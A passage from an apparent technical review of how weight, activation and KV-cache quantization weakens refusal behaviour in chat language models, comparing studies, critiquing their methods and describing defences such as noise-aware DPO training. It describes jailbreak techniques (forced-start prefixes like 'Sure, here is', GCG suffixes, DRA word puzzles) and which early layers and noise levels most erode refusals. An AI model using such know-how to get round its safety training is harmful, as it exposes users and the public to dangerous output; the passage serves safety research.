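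If r is spread over thousands of channels, as these numbers suggest, then the channels' rounding errors should mostly cancel along r, and moderate rounding of activations should do r little harm. A step wide enough to round most ordinary channels to zero at once would be more dangerous. Siu and colleagues did not check whether the few large entries of r lie in the outlier channels. Their result also concerns the main activation vector, which the model multiplies by weight matrices to get keys and values, and these have their own channels.

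### Taming outliers by scaling or rotation

Methods for low-bit activations mostly rely on one identity. For any invertible matrix T,

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

In exact arithmetic the output is the same, but the software now rounds WT and T⁻¹X instead of W and X. A good choice of T makes the new matrices easier to round.

SmoothQuant uses a diagonal T, which divides each activation channel j by a factor s_j and multiplies the weights that meet it by the same factor. Xiao and colleagues set

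s_j = (largest activation in channel j)^a / (largest weight for channel j)^(1−a)

where a, the migration strength, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose channel A has activations up to 2, channel B has activations up to 50, and the weights for both reach 0.5. With a = 0.5, the factors are 2 and 10. The activations now reach 1 and 5 instead of 2 and 50, and the weights reach 1 and 5 instead of 0.5 and 0.5. Channel A's share of the 256 levels rises from about 10 to about 51.

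This makes the weights harder to quantize, because their channels had equal ranges and now differ by a factor of five. With a = 1, the activation channels would have equal ranges and the weight channels would differ by a factor of 25. On OPT-175B, Xiao and colleagues found that only values of a between about 0.4 and 0.6 kept both the activation and weight errors small, and they used 0.85 for Llama-2-7B. They usually fold the division by s_j into the previous layer's weights before deployment, so it adds no time during a run. The factors s_j come from the same calibration text as the static scales, so harmful requests with unusually large activations could be a problem here too.

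Rotation methods such as QuaRot (Ashkboos et al., 2024) choose a T that mixes channels. T is often a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 apart from a common factor, so it spreads each outlier evenly over all the channels.

Rounding the four values 0.2, −0.4, 0.6 and 16 to 4 bits with a symmetric scale gives a step of 16/7, or about 2.29, and turns them into 0, 0, 0 and 16. Applying a Hadamard rotation before rounding changes the values to 8.2, −7.4, −8.4 and 8.0, which reduces the step to 1.2. Rounding these and rotating back gives 0.6, −0.6, 0.6 and 16.2. The small values no longer become zero, and the total squared error falls from 0.56 to 0.24. With n channels, rotation can shrink a lone outlier by a factor of up to √n, which is about 11 for a 128-channel attention head.

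Rotation mixes all the channels, and the rounding error with them, so it doesn't need the refusal signal to be in any particular channel. It should help most when narrow channels carry the signal and lose resolution because of outliers. Xu and colleagues rotated each attention head's keys and values in a 2-bit cache. Gemma-2-9B's conditional flip rate fell from 91.7% to zero, but Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 80.2% to 92.4%. They attribute the rise to overlap, because rotation takes resolution away from wide channels that carry refusal. The same rotation at 4 bits lowered Qwen's rate from 90.3% to 78.6%, so overlap can't be the whole explanation.

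## Experiments on weight-only quantization

The drop in refusals from weight-only quantization is the baseline for judging activation and KV-cache quantization. With 8-bit weights, refusal rates usually change by about three percentage points or less, which is hard to tell from chance. Results for 4-bit weights vary far more. Some models refuse more often, others give safe answers up to 9 points less often, and one author measured drops in refusal rates of 16 to 44 points.

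### 8-bit weights

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, quantized Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B to 8 and 4 bits. In a "forced start" test, Kaya gave each version 562 harmful requests along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which makes refusals easier to break. A judge model classified whether the rest of each answer was harmful. At 8 bits, the share of harmful answers changed by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points in the three models, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

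The judge's labels for individual requests were less stable. They changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the requests, although the 8-bit models predicted reference text almost exactly as well as the originals. According to Kaya, this happens because many answers are close to the border between complying and refusing, so a tiny error can change an early word and turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse.

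Random sampling has a similar effect without any quantization. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a safety-label flip rate for Llama-3.1-8B of 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. A higher temperature makes the model choose less likely words more often. A flip rate of a few percent after cache rounding could therefore come from any small disturbance.

Other studies also found small changes at 8 bits. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports that refusal rates in four small models stayed within 2.6 points of their 16-bit rates. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) used SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should refuse. Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7% of them at 16 bits and 13.3% at 8 bits, while compliance in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B rose from 56.7% to 59.8%.

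*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) reports a much larger loss. On AdvBench, 16-bit Llama-2-7B-chat had an ASR of 0.3%, which rose to 29.8% when the sampling settings were changed to provoke harmful answers. Under the same attack, the ASR was 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits for versions quantized with AWQ, which scales weights before rounding so that those multiplied by large activations lose less accuracy. Quantization therefore added 9 to 13 points, and the rest of the increase came from the changed sampling settings.

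Even that increase is hard to attribute to rounding error. Rounding is much finer at 8 bits than at 4, yet about three quarters of the increase already appeared at 8 bits. Random variation at the high temperature, or some other difference between the runs, may explain part of it. The results for Gemma-7B are also uncertain, because the paper gives its 8-bit ASR as 17.7% in a table and 15.1% in the text.

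The other three methods in *Q-resafe*, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, all fine-tune the model on extra data. With ten ordinary chat examples, 4-bit Llama-2-7B-chat had an ASR of 17% to 42%, depending on the method, and with ten openly harmful examples it had an ASR of 71% to 85%. The 8-bit versions had nearly as high an ASR, which suggests that fine-tuning caused most of the safety loss. *Q-resafe* cites earlier work in which slight fine-tuning weakened the safety of full-precision models, but its comparison doesn't include a 16-bit model fine-tuned on the same examples.

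### 4-bit and 2-bit weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii et al., 2025) provides the most useful 4-bit baseline for the larger models in cache and activation experiments. It uses the 1,067 questions from an existing safety benchmark that GPT-4o predicted a model would probably decline. Gemma 2 27B then classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

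The experiments compared AWQ with three other methods. QUIK leaves the most sensitive vectors unrounded. QuIP# and AQLM use vector quantization, which replaces short groups of weights with entries from a stored table.

| Weights | Safe answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe answers, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4 bits, QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4 bits, QuIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |
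| 2 bits, QuIP# | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| 2 bits, AQLM | 89.0% | 77.9% |

With this many questions, a difference of one or two points could be chance, but the larger differences are real. QUIK was the best 4-bit method for Llama and the worst for Mistral, and AQLM at 2 bits did better than QuIP# at 4 bits in Llama, so neither the method nor the bit width alone predicts the loss.

Five linguists also labelled the answers of four Llama versions and put gibberish in a separate "error" class. Between the 16-bit version and the 2-bit QuIP# version, safe answers fell from 90.6% to 78.8%, while unsafe answers rose from 7.4% to 13.5% and errors from 0.7% to 6.3%. More unsafe answers account for about half of the drop in safe answers, and more errors for most of the rest. By the judge model's labels, safe answers fell by 8.8 points, compared with 11.8 by the linguists' labels.

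The study also shows that a multiple-choice test measures refusal poorly. Kharinaev and colleagues included a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal direction removed, and the linguists labelled 37.0% of its answers unsafe. This version and the original both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test.

### Conflicting results in smaller models

Kadadekar, an independent researcher working alone, reported the largest losses from ordinary 4-bit weights. He tested Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. Xu and colleagues also used Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in their cache tests. Kadadekar's later experiment with an FP8 cache uses the same test pipeline, so a flaw in the pipeline could affect both sets of his results.

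Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), the detailed report on the same data, gives refusal rates from a judge model and from a search for typical refusal phrases. The table shows the judge model's rate, with the phrase-search rate in brackets. Q4_K_M is a 4-bit format (about 4.85 bits per weight) from llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers.

| Model | 16 bits | Q4_K_M | AWQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits |
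|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0% (93.6%) | 99.5% (90.5%) | 62.6% (31.8%) | 55.7% (25.5%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0% (76.4%) | 100.0% (66.4%) | 77.3% (53.6%) | 78.2% (55.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91.8% (84.1%) | 90.5% (80.0%) | 75.5% (59.5%) | 62.3% (36.4%) |
| Phi-2 | 70.0% (58.6%) | 72.7% (55.0%) | – | 41.9% (3.2%) |

In Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ and GPTQ lowered refusal rates by 12 to 19 points, as measured by the phrase search. Kadadekar concludes that the quantization method matters more than the number of bits.

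However, the models also ran in different software, with the 16-bit and Q4_K_M models in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ models in Transformers. According to the report, all of them received the same prompt templates, but it has no refusal results for the 16-bit models in Transformers, so the effect of the software is unknown.

Another of Kadadekar's results makes this a serious concern. When he quantized Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ, the overlap between its text and reference answers rose by 27 points. He interprets such gains as a sign that the model has stopped giving short refusals. But rounding error is unlikely to cause so large a gain, whereas a change in how the software presents the prompt could affect both quality and refusals.

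Kaya also tested AWQ and GPTQ on Llama-3.2-3B, comparing each with the original model in the same software. AWQ raised compliance with 400 jailbreak prompts by 1.0 point, which is within chance, and GPTQ lowered it by 5.2 points. Kadadekar, using a judge to score responses, found about 22 points fewer refusals with either method. The two studies used different prompts and different quantization granularity (128 weights per scale for Kadadekar, 64 for Kaya), so neither strictly replicates the other.

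Another study with AWQ also makes a general collapse in safety unlikely. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine chat models with 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ at six temperatures, using six judge models. At 4 bits, the ASR stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest loss was in SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, whose ASR rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher temperatures made individual decisions much less stable but did not systematically add to the effect of quantization.

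The Q4_K_M results are more reliable because Kadadekar ran those models in the same software as the baseline. Refusal rates, as scored by the judge, changed by at most 2.7 points in each of the six models. Kaya tested Q4_K_M in the two models that had shifted under other 4-bit formats and found no significant change in either.

### Why 4-bit models shift in opposite directions

Kaya's main experiment asked whether a change in refusals comes from the size of the weight error or from its exact pattern. The default 4-bit format in mlx-lm, a program for Apple computers, produced two clear shifts:

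- In the forced-start test, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 24.2% of the requests, up from 18.0% at 16 bits.
- On the 400 jailbreak prompts, with no forced start, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8%, down from 45.0%.

Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test. Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not simply become better at recognising harm.

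These results also give approximate conditional flip rates that can be compared with cache experiments. Quantized Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 68 of the 461 requests (14.8%) that the original model had not answered harmfully. Quantized Llama complied with 13 of the 220 prompts (5.9%) that the original model had not complied with, even though it refused more overall. The Qwen test was harsher than a plain list of harmful requests because of the forced start.

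For these two models, Kaya then added altered versions of the rounding error to the original weights. Three versions shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, and three replaced them with random noise of the same size. On average, these six versions changed compliance by only +0.4 points in Qwen and −1.1 in Llama. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the estimated shifts, to −3.0 points in Qwen and +3.7 in Llama, though neither was significant on its own.

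Individual altered versions of Llama varied widely around the average, with shifts ranging from −7.3 to +6.5 points. A single 4-bit model is therefore a poor baseline for a cache experiment, because rounding the same weights differently could change refusals by several points in either direction.

These shifts can also occur with little change in perplexity. With the rounding error scaled to half its real size, Llama's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points, while its average log-probability loss on the original model's harmless replies rose by only 0.005 per token, or about 0.5% in perplexity.

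The refusal direction is not a reliable predictor either. Kadadekar found a cosine similarity above 0.97 between the directions before and after AWQ and GPTQ in every model, including those with the largest measured losses. Kaya found that the real error moved activations along the direction as expected, but errors also did this in models whose behaviour stayed the same.

Engineers can also try to protect refusals while they round the weights. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, give each weight a safety score:

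safety score = sensitivity on AdvBench − β × sensitivity on ordinary instructions

Sensitivity is the average squared gradient of the model's loss, which measures how much a small change in a weight affects the loss. β sets the balance between the two terms. The method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits.

Al Hakim et al. tested Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in English, Korean and Arabic. They report that quantization weakened safety, especially outside English, and that protecting certain weights reduced the loss of safety. They also tested SmoothQuant, which rounds activations, so their general conclusion is not about weight-only quantization alone. Kharinaev et al. and Kadadekar used English prompts, so their results may understate the loss in other languages.

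### Differences that come from the judge or the prompts

In Kadadekar's tests, the phrase search can show a large drop in refusals where the judge shows almost none. With Q2_K, a llama.cpp format of about 2.5 bits per weight, Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell from 93.6% to 36.8% by the phrase search, but only from 100.0% to 97.7% by the judge. In Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), the two methods differ by more than 20 percentage points for 23 of the 51 model versions. The gap was 64 to 71 points for the llama.cpp versions of Mistral-7B, because the phrase search missed most of that model's refusals.

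Judge models also differ. Agnihotri and colleagues found that 16-bit Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7% of SORRY-Bench requests according to one judge, and 35.9% according to another in a separate run. At 4 bits, the rate was 4.3 points higher with the first judge, or 13 answers out of 300, and 8.2 points higher with the second.

Answer length may be a simpler reason that people disagree with judge models. The forced-start shift in Qwen2.5-3B was +6.2 points according to Kaya's judge and +19.4 according to Kaya's own labels (95% interval 6 to 33). Most of the disagreement was over answers cut off by the 128-token limit. Kaya counted an answer as harmful once it had clearly begun to help, whereas the judge tended to look for the harmful content itself.

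Incoherent text can also be scored as compliance. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, 4-bit Qwen3-1.7B complied with 77.6% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 56.7% at 16 bits. But 42% of its answers were so repetitive that they counted as incoherent, up from 3%. At least 19.6% of its answers were therefore scored as compliant despite being incoherent, which is almost as large as the 20.9-point increase in compliance.

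Supplying the first words of the model's answer can also make a difference disappear. When Kaya began each reply to the 400 jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", the difference between 4-bit and 16-bit Llama-3.2-3B shrank from −10.3 points to −1.3 and was no longer significant.

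## Experiments that quantize activations alone

Rounding weights to 8 bits usually changes refusal rates by about three percentage points or less. When Zhang and colleagues kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits and rounded only its activations to 8 bits, the number of harmful answers to 520 requests rose from 1 to 218. If this result is typical, 8-bit activations are far more dangerous than 8-bit weights. But Zhang and colleagues don't explain important settings, and the few comparable tests found much smaller effects.

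### Rounded activations in Llama-3.1-8B

Zhang and colleagues used two existing methods, SmoothQuant and OmniQuant, without retraining the model. Both methods rescale channels, but OmniQuant tunes the scaling on sample text. The researchers gave each version the AdvBench requests and counted the harmful answers with their judge model. The last column of the table gives the typical size (standard deviation) of the error in the activations that enter a feed-forward block.

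| Setting | ASR | Perplexity | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.19% | 8.05 | – |
| W16A8, SmoothQuant | 41.92% | 9.56 | 0.027 |
| W16A8, OmniQuant | 33.46% | 9.85 | 0.029 |
| W16A4, SmoothQuant | 55.19% | 10.35 | 0.035 |
| W16A4, OmniQuant | 47.11% | 10.79 | 0.036 |

The experiments also covered approximations other than rounding. Some systems encrypt the user's text so that the server never sees it, and they replace the model's non-linear functions with polynomials, which take less computation under encryption. Four such systems had ASRs between 21% and 58% and perplexities between 11.28 and 43.74.

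Setting the smallest activations to zero caused damage that was harder to detect. Zeroing a tenth of the activations raised ASR to 5.00% and left perplexity at 8.05. Zeroing a quarter raised ASR to 28.85% but perplexity only to 8.09, so checking perplexity alone would have missed the damage.

### Random noise in ten models

To find out whether this happens in other models, Zhang and colleagues replaced the real errors with random noise. They modelled a feed-forward block as

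output = ( f( (e + ε_up) · W_up ) + ε_down ) · W_down

Here e is the token's vector, W_up and W_down are the block's two weight matrices, f is a non-linear function, and ε_up and ε_down are the errors in the activations that each matrix receives. On ordinary instructions, both errors were centred on zero. ε_up followed a bell curve, and ε_down had a sharper peak and longer tails.

They then added noise of these two shapes to ten chat models, at one of the two places at a time, and increased its size step by step. ASR generally climbed to a peak while perplexity stayed fairly low. With more noise, perplexity shot up and ASR collapsed, because the models wrote rows of hash signs or repeated "I'm I'm I'm". Zhang and colleagues call the noise level with the highest ASR the *most vulnerable approximation* (MVA). These are some of the peaks for noise added before W_up:

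| Model | ASR without noise | ASR at peak | Perplexity without noise | Perplexity at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.34% | 56.73% | 7.84 | 7.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19% | 69.23% | 8.05 | 14.79 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.00% | 82.61% | 6.71 | 24.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.61% | 73.18% | 6.13 | 6.40 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.15% | 82.47% | 4.61 | 12.09 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.00% | 37.48% | 5.74 | 5.81 |

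Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B are clear examples of models that lose refusals while still predicting text normally. Llama-3.1-8B is not, because its perplexity rose by 84%, although Zhang and colleagues use it as their example and write that its ASR rose to 69.23% with almost no effect on utility. Across all ten models and both places, perplexity rose by less than 20% at 7 of the 20 peaks and more than doubled at another 7.

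The ASR peaks understate the evidence that safety fails before fluency, because ASR starts to rise at lower noise levels, where perplexity has changed less. But the extent to which safety fails first varies widely between models, and for some of them a perplexity check would have revealed the problem.

### Early layers and shifted activations

Zhang and colleagues also added the MVA noise to only some of the layers. Noise in the first few layers caused nearly all the damage, and noise confined to later layers hardly raised ASR. The sensitive layers were the first four in the Llama and Phi models, the first five in the Qwen models, Mixtral and Zephyr, and the first seven in Mistral-7B. This may be partly because every later layer processes an error made in the first one. Engineers could leave a handful of early layers at 16 bits and round the activations everywhere else, but Zhang and colleagues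 did not test that.

They attribute the lost refusals to noise making harmful requests look harmless to the model. For AdvBench requests and ordinary instructions, they projected the first-layer activations at the last token of each prompt onto a plane. In Llama-2-7B, the two groups formed separate clusters until noise was added, which scattered the harmful requests so that they overlapped with the ordinary ones. The average cosine similarity between harmful requests (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) fell from 0.52 to 0.40.

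Independent noise makes any two vectors less similar, so the fall from 0.52 to 0.40 isn't evidence of a shift towards harmless requests. If the noise has ρ times the energy (squared length) of the activations, it divides the similarity by 1 + ρ. A ρ of 0.3, which means noise about 55% as long as the activation vectors, would produce this fall without pushing them in any particular direction. The similarity between harmful and harmless requests before and after the noise would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it.

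### QuadA, a defence that trains with noise

Companies that run open models often have neither the data nor the computing power to repeat safety training, so Zhang and colleagues designed their defence for the developers who release the models. They call it QuadA, from "Activation Approximation-Aware Alignment", and it adds noise to ordinary DPO training:

1. Find the model's MVA, the noise level that produces the most harmful answers.
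2. Find the early layers where noise does the most damage.
3. Add MVA noise to those layers during DPO, so that the model learns to prefer the safe answer despite the disturbance.
4. Reward the model when its first-layer activations for different training requests are similar, to keep harmful requests clustered.

The loss that training minimises is

−mean log σ( β log [π(good) / π_ref(good)] − β log [π(bad) / π_ref(bad)] ) − λ × mean cosine similarity

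π(good) and π(bad) are the probabilities that the noisy model gives to the better and worse answers, π_ref is the same for a fixed reference model, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.1 and λ to 0.5. If the trained model and the reference give equal probabilities, the first term is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the good answer 1,000 times as likely and the bad one 1,000 times less likely, the term falls to 0.22.

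The formula in the paper also adds noise to the reference model. On their project page, Zhang and colleagues use the original model without noise, because its answers are already harmless. The noise-free version makes more sense as a training target.

They trained all ten models for one pass over 73,900 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of safety preferences, and tested them with noise again. ASR was at most 1.05% in every model and 0.19% in Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary DPO on the same data, without noise, left ASR between 36% and 81%. Adding noise to every layer during training instead of only the early ones raised perplexity substantially without making the models safer.

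QuadA also reduced the success rate of jailbreak prompts. GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request, succeeded on 36.0% of requests to the original Llama-3.1-8B, 34.9% after ordinary DPO and none after QuadA. DRA, which hides the request in a word puzzle, succeeded on 75.3% of requests to the original model, 58.4% after DPO and 0.2% after QuadA. The highest success rate after QuadA was 10.4%, for DRA against Phi-3.5-Mini.

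One of the control experiments is hard to believe given these results. When Zhang and colleagues trained with noise 10% stronger than the MVA, Llama-3.1-8B still had an ASR of 45.79%, and the other nine models ranged from 22% to 62%. Yet they report that models trained at exactly the MVA stay safe when the test noise exceeds it. It's unclear why slightly stronger training noise would leave a model almost unprotected.

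The evaluation tested robustness to activation errors only with random noise, not real rounding, so whether QuadA protects a W16A8 model has to be inferred. It also measured usefulness only by perplexity, which would not show whether the model had learned to refuse harmless requests too.

### Problems with the 8-bit result

At W16A8 with SmoothQuant, perplexity rose by 19%, from 8.05 to 9.56. That is an extra loss of 0.17 per token, over 30 times the increase at which Kaya saw Llama-3.2-3B's compliance shift. A rise this large would make most engineers check their settings for a mistake, since 8-bit activations can come much closer to the original. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training with reinforcement learning, reports a divergence of only 0.0055 between the next-token predictions of Qwen3-32B at W8A8 and at 16 bits, where 0 means identical. The W8A8 model computed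 a new quantization scale for every token.

Zhang and colleagues do not state whether they used static or dynamic scales, or how many values shared a scale. The only formula they give for a scale is 15 / max|X|, where X is the activation vector, as an example of 4-bit rounding. Read literally, it gives each token one dynamic scale, shared by all its channels. On their poster, they apply the formula to 1.4, 3.2 and −7.5, which become the codes 3, 6 and −15 and are then converted back to 1.5, 3.0 and −7.5.

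Codes from −15 to 15 cover 31 values, which need 5 bits rather than 4. A normal symmetric 4-bit grid runs from −7 to 7 and would restore the three numbers as 1.1, 3.2 and −7.5. If the experiments used the same range as the example, the results labeled W16A4 are closer to W16A5.

The error sizes are a bigger problem. Over a fixed range, the error at 4 bits should be roughly 17 times the error at 8 bits, but in the SmoothQuant results it grew only from 0.027 at 8 bits to 0.035 at 4 bits.

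Each error figure gives an estimate of the quantization range. An error of 0.027 implies a step √12 times as wide, or 0.094, and 127 steps on each side of zero reach about ±12. The activations have a standard deviation of about 0.35, judging by the figures for zeroed activations. A few outliers that share a scale with the other values would produce a range this wide.

At 4 bits, the same range would need a step of 1.7. Nearly all ordinary values would round to zero, and the error would be close to 0.35, ten times the reported 0.035. The reported error implies a range of only about ±0.85 on a normal 4-bit grid, or ±1.8 if the codes go up to 15. With a range of ±0.85, 8-bit rounding would have had an error of about 0.002.

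So the two settings probably differed in more than bit width, or the reported errors include something besides rounding, such as errors carried over from earlier layers. Either way, the W16A8 model's activation errors were almost as large as the W16A4 model's, which would explain why its ASR was nearly as high. The 41.92% figure is a credible measurement of the effect that errors of that size can have, but it is weak evidence about 8-bit activations with well-chosen scales.

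Error size alone doesn't determine the damage, though. BumbleBee, one of the encryption-friendly systems, had almost the same estimated errors as SmoothQuant at 8 bits (0.026 against 0.027 before W_up, and 0.018 against 0.019 before W_down), but its ASR was 20.56%, half of SmoothQuant's, and its perplexity was higher, at 11.28. Rounding can also erase small signals, which random noise does not do, so the noise experiments are only a rough guide to quantization.

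The prompt format could have made refusals more fragile. Zhang and colleagues put every request to all ten models in the template of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The template introduces "an instruction that describes a task" and asks for a response, whereas chat models learn to refuse within their own formats, which put special markers around each turn. The 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B still gave only one harmful answer in the Alpaca template, so the template alone didn't disable refusals, but it may have moved many requests closer to the point where the model complies. Repeating the test in Llama's own format would show whether it did.

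The retrained judge is a smaller concern. Zhang and colleagues retrained it to prevent false alarms, so any resulting change in ASR should be a decrease. All 120 hand-labelled answers came from DRA's word puzzles, which have little in common with the plain AdvBench requests in the quantization tests. The paper does not report ASR from the original classifier. The retraining matters more for QuadA's score against DRA, because the judge was trained on examples of that attack.

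The judge is also unlikely to have counted broken text as harmful, so the answers that Zhang and colleagues counted at W16A8 were probably readable and harmful, as they report. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, scored the same outputs with three judges, including the original HarmBench classifier. With 4-bit weights and activations, Qwen2-7B had a perplexity of 3,232 and was plainly broken. The HarmBench classifier gave it an ASR of 0%, while Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, gave it 72% and a search for refusal phrases gave it 100%.

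Zhang and colleagues published their code as *Artifact* (2025), with one script for the safety tests and another for QuadA, so anyone can check the missing settings. No one seems to have published an independent replication of the W16A8 experiment.

Al Hakim and colleagues came closest to testing activation quantization alone when they applied SmoothQuant, which normally rounds the weights too, to Llama-3.1-8B. On the English part of MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, unsafe answers rose from 15.98% to 16.40%, far less than the run-to-run standard deviation of 3.3 points. A 40-point loss from quantizing activations alone should have been visible in this test. However, MultiJail's requests differ from AdvBench's, and the 16-bit model was already much less safe on them. In the same study, 99.8% of Gemma-7B's answers were invalid under SmoothQuant.

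### Activation noise compared with weight noise

Liu and colleagues also ran the most useful activation-only test besides Zhang and colleagues' own, though Jian Lou is a co-author of both papers. They added random noise to the activations of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, left the weights alone, and sized the noise as a percentage of the activations' standard deviation. In separate runs, they added noise to the weights or rounded the weights to 4 bits. These are the Llama-3-8B results on HarmBench requests:

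| Change to the model | Perplexity | ASR, HarmBench classifier | ASR, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.28 | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| Activation noise, 5% | 9.58 | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| Activation noise, 8% | 12.32 | 20.3% | 19.3% |
| Activation noise, 10% | 15.90 | 25.7% | 37.3% |
| Activation noise, 12% | 22.33 | 23.3% | 62.7% |
| Weight noise, weakest | 10.43 | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Weight noise, middle | 13.89 | 15.7% | 15.3% |
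| Weight noise, strongest | 20.75 | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| 4-bit weights (W4A16) | 9.03 | 21.0% | 18.3% |

With 5% noise, perplexity reached 9.58, almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues measured for SmoothQuant at 8 bits. ASR rose by 3.5 points, compared with 42 points in their test. Their error of 0.027 is about 8% of the activations' standard deviation, and 8% noise raised ASR by 9.7 points in this experiment. The gap has several possible causes, because the model version, the requests, the prompt format and the places where the noise entered all differed. Still, a 42-point rise looks like the high end of what such errors do.

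The attack success rate (ASR) rose and then fell here too. Between 10% and 12% noise, ASR dropped slightly according to the HarmBench classifier, while perplexity kept rising. Over the same interval, ASR jumped to 62.7% according to Llama Guard 3, so the peak depends partly on the judge.

Qwen2-7B was more robust. Its ASR by the HarmBench classifier was 29.7% without noise, 30.4% with 10% noise and 33.9% with 15% noise, and the 15% noise raised perplexity from 7.60 to 10.47. Zhang and colleagues had raised the same model's ASR on AdvBench from 0.38% to 52.16%, but with enough noise to increase perplexity from 8.46 to 14.01. Moderate activation error seems to damage Qwen2-7B's text prediction at least as soon as it damages its refusals.

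Liu and colleagues also perturbed the weights of one layer at a time and ranked the layers by how much safety declined. The most sensitive layers, counting from 0, were 12, 24, 29 and 31 in Llama-3-8B and 11, 12 and 19 in Qwen2-7B. None is among the early layers that Zhang and colleagues found most sensitive to activation noise. Both findings can be right because they concern different kinds of error. If so, a list of layers to protect from weight rounding may be of no use for activation rounding.

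Liu and colleagues' own defence had a smaller effect than QuadA. It starts with 100 steps of ordinary safety fine-tuning on 800 examples. Ten further steps use *zeroth-order* optimisation, which nudges the weights in a random direction and in the opposite one, then moves them towards whichever gives the lower loss. Because this method measures the loss on slightly disturbed weights, it should favour weights that tolerate small disturbances. With 8% activation noise, Llama-3-8B's ASR fell from 20.3% to 15.3% after the fine-tuning and to 13.7% after the extra steps. Liu and colleagues used about a hundredth as much training data as Zhang and colleagues and did not add activation noise during training, which could account for much of the difference.

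Comparing activation noise with weight noise gives the most direct evidence on whether activations are the weak point. In Llama-3-8B, activation noise reduced refusals more than weight noise did at a similar perplexity. The attack success rate (ASR) was 20.3% with activation noise at a perplexity of 12.32, and 15.7% with weight noise at 13.89. Real 4-bit weight rounding was worse than either kind of noise at low perplexity, with an ASR of 21.0% at 9.03. In Qwen2-7B, the two kinds of noise had similar effects, with an ASR of 33.9% for activations at a perplexity of 10.47 and 31.4% for weights at 9.96. Rounding Qwen2-7B's weights to 4 bits slightly lowered ASR, to 27.7%.

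## Experiments that quantize weights and activations together

Engineers rarely round activations alone. They choose between a weight-only format and the same format with rounded activations, such as W8 and W8A8, or W4 and W4A8. The two formats in each pair take the same memory, so a study that tests both can show how much damage rounding the activations adds.

Quantizing activations to 8 bits along with the weights causes almost no further loss of general ability when the software computes a new scale for every token. With 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4), plain rounding destroys the model's abilities, but special methods recover most of them. These studies include very few tests of refusal, and most of their "safety" scores come from multiple-choice or yes/no questions.

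### Three kinds of rounding in the same models

Li and colleagues quantized the same chat models in three ways: the weights alone, the weights plus activations, and the KV cache. They left out activation-only quantization because it does little to speed up a trained model.

Their tests included MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10. The table shows averages over the two turns, calculated from their scores.

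| Setting | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 4.73 | 6.35 |
| W8 | 4.60 | 6.40 |
| W8A8 | 4.37 | 6.41 |
| W4 | 4.89 | 6.16 |
| W4A8 | 4.67 | 6.15 |
| W4A4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KV8 | 4.73 | 6.56 |
| KV4 | 4.81 | 6.39 |
| KV3 | 3.57 | 5.61 |

Adding 8-bit activations to quantized weights changed the score by less than a quarter of a point. That is within the test's noise, since LLaMA2-7B scored higher with 4-bit weights (W4) than at 16 bits. With 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4), both models got the lowest possible grade, and Li and colleagues found that no model gave a meaningful reply to any question.

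ETHICS, the test of moral judgements, comes closer to measuring refusal. The model has to answer "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues marked a reply wrong if it contained neither word or both, so a model that declined to judge was also marked wrong.

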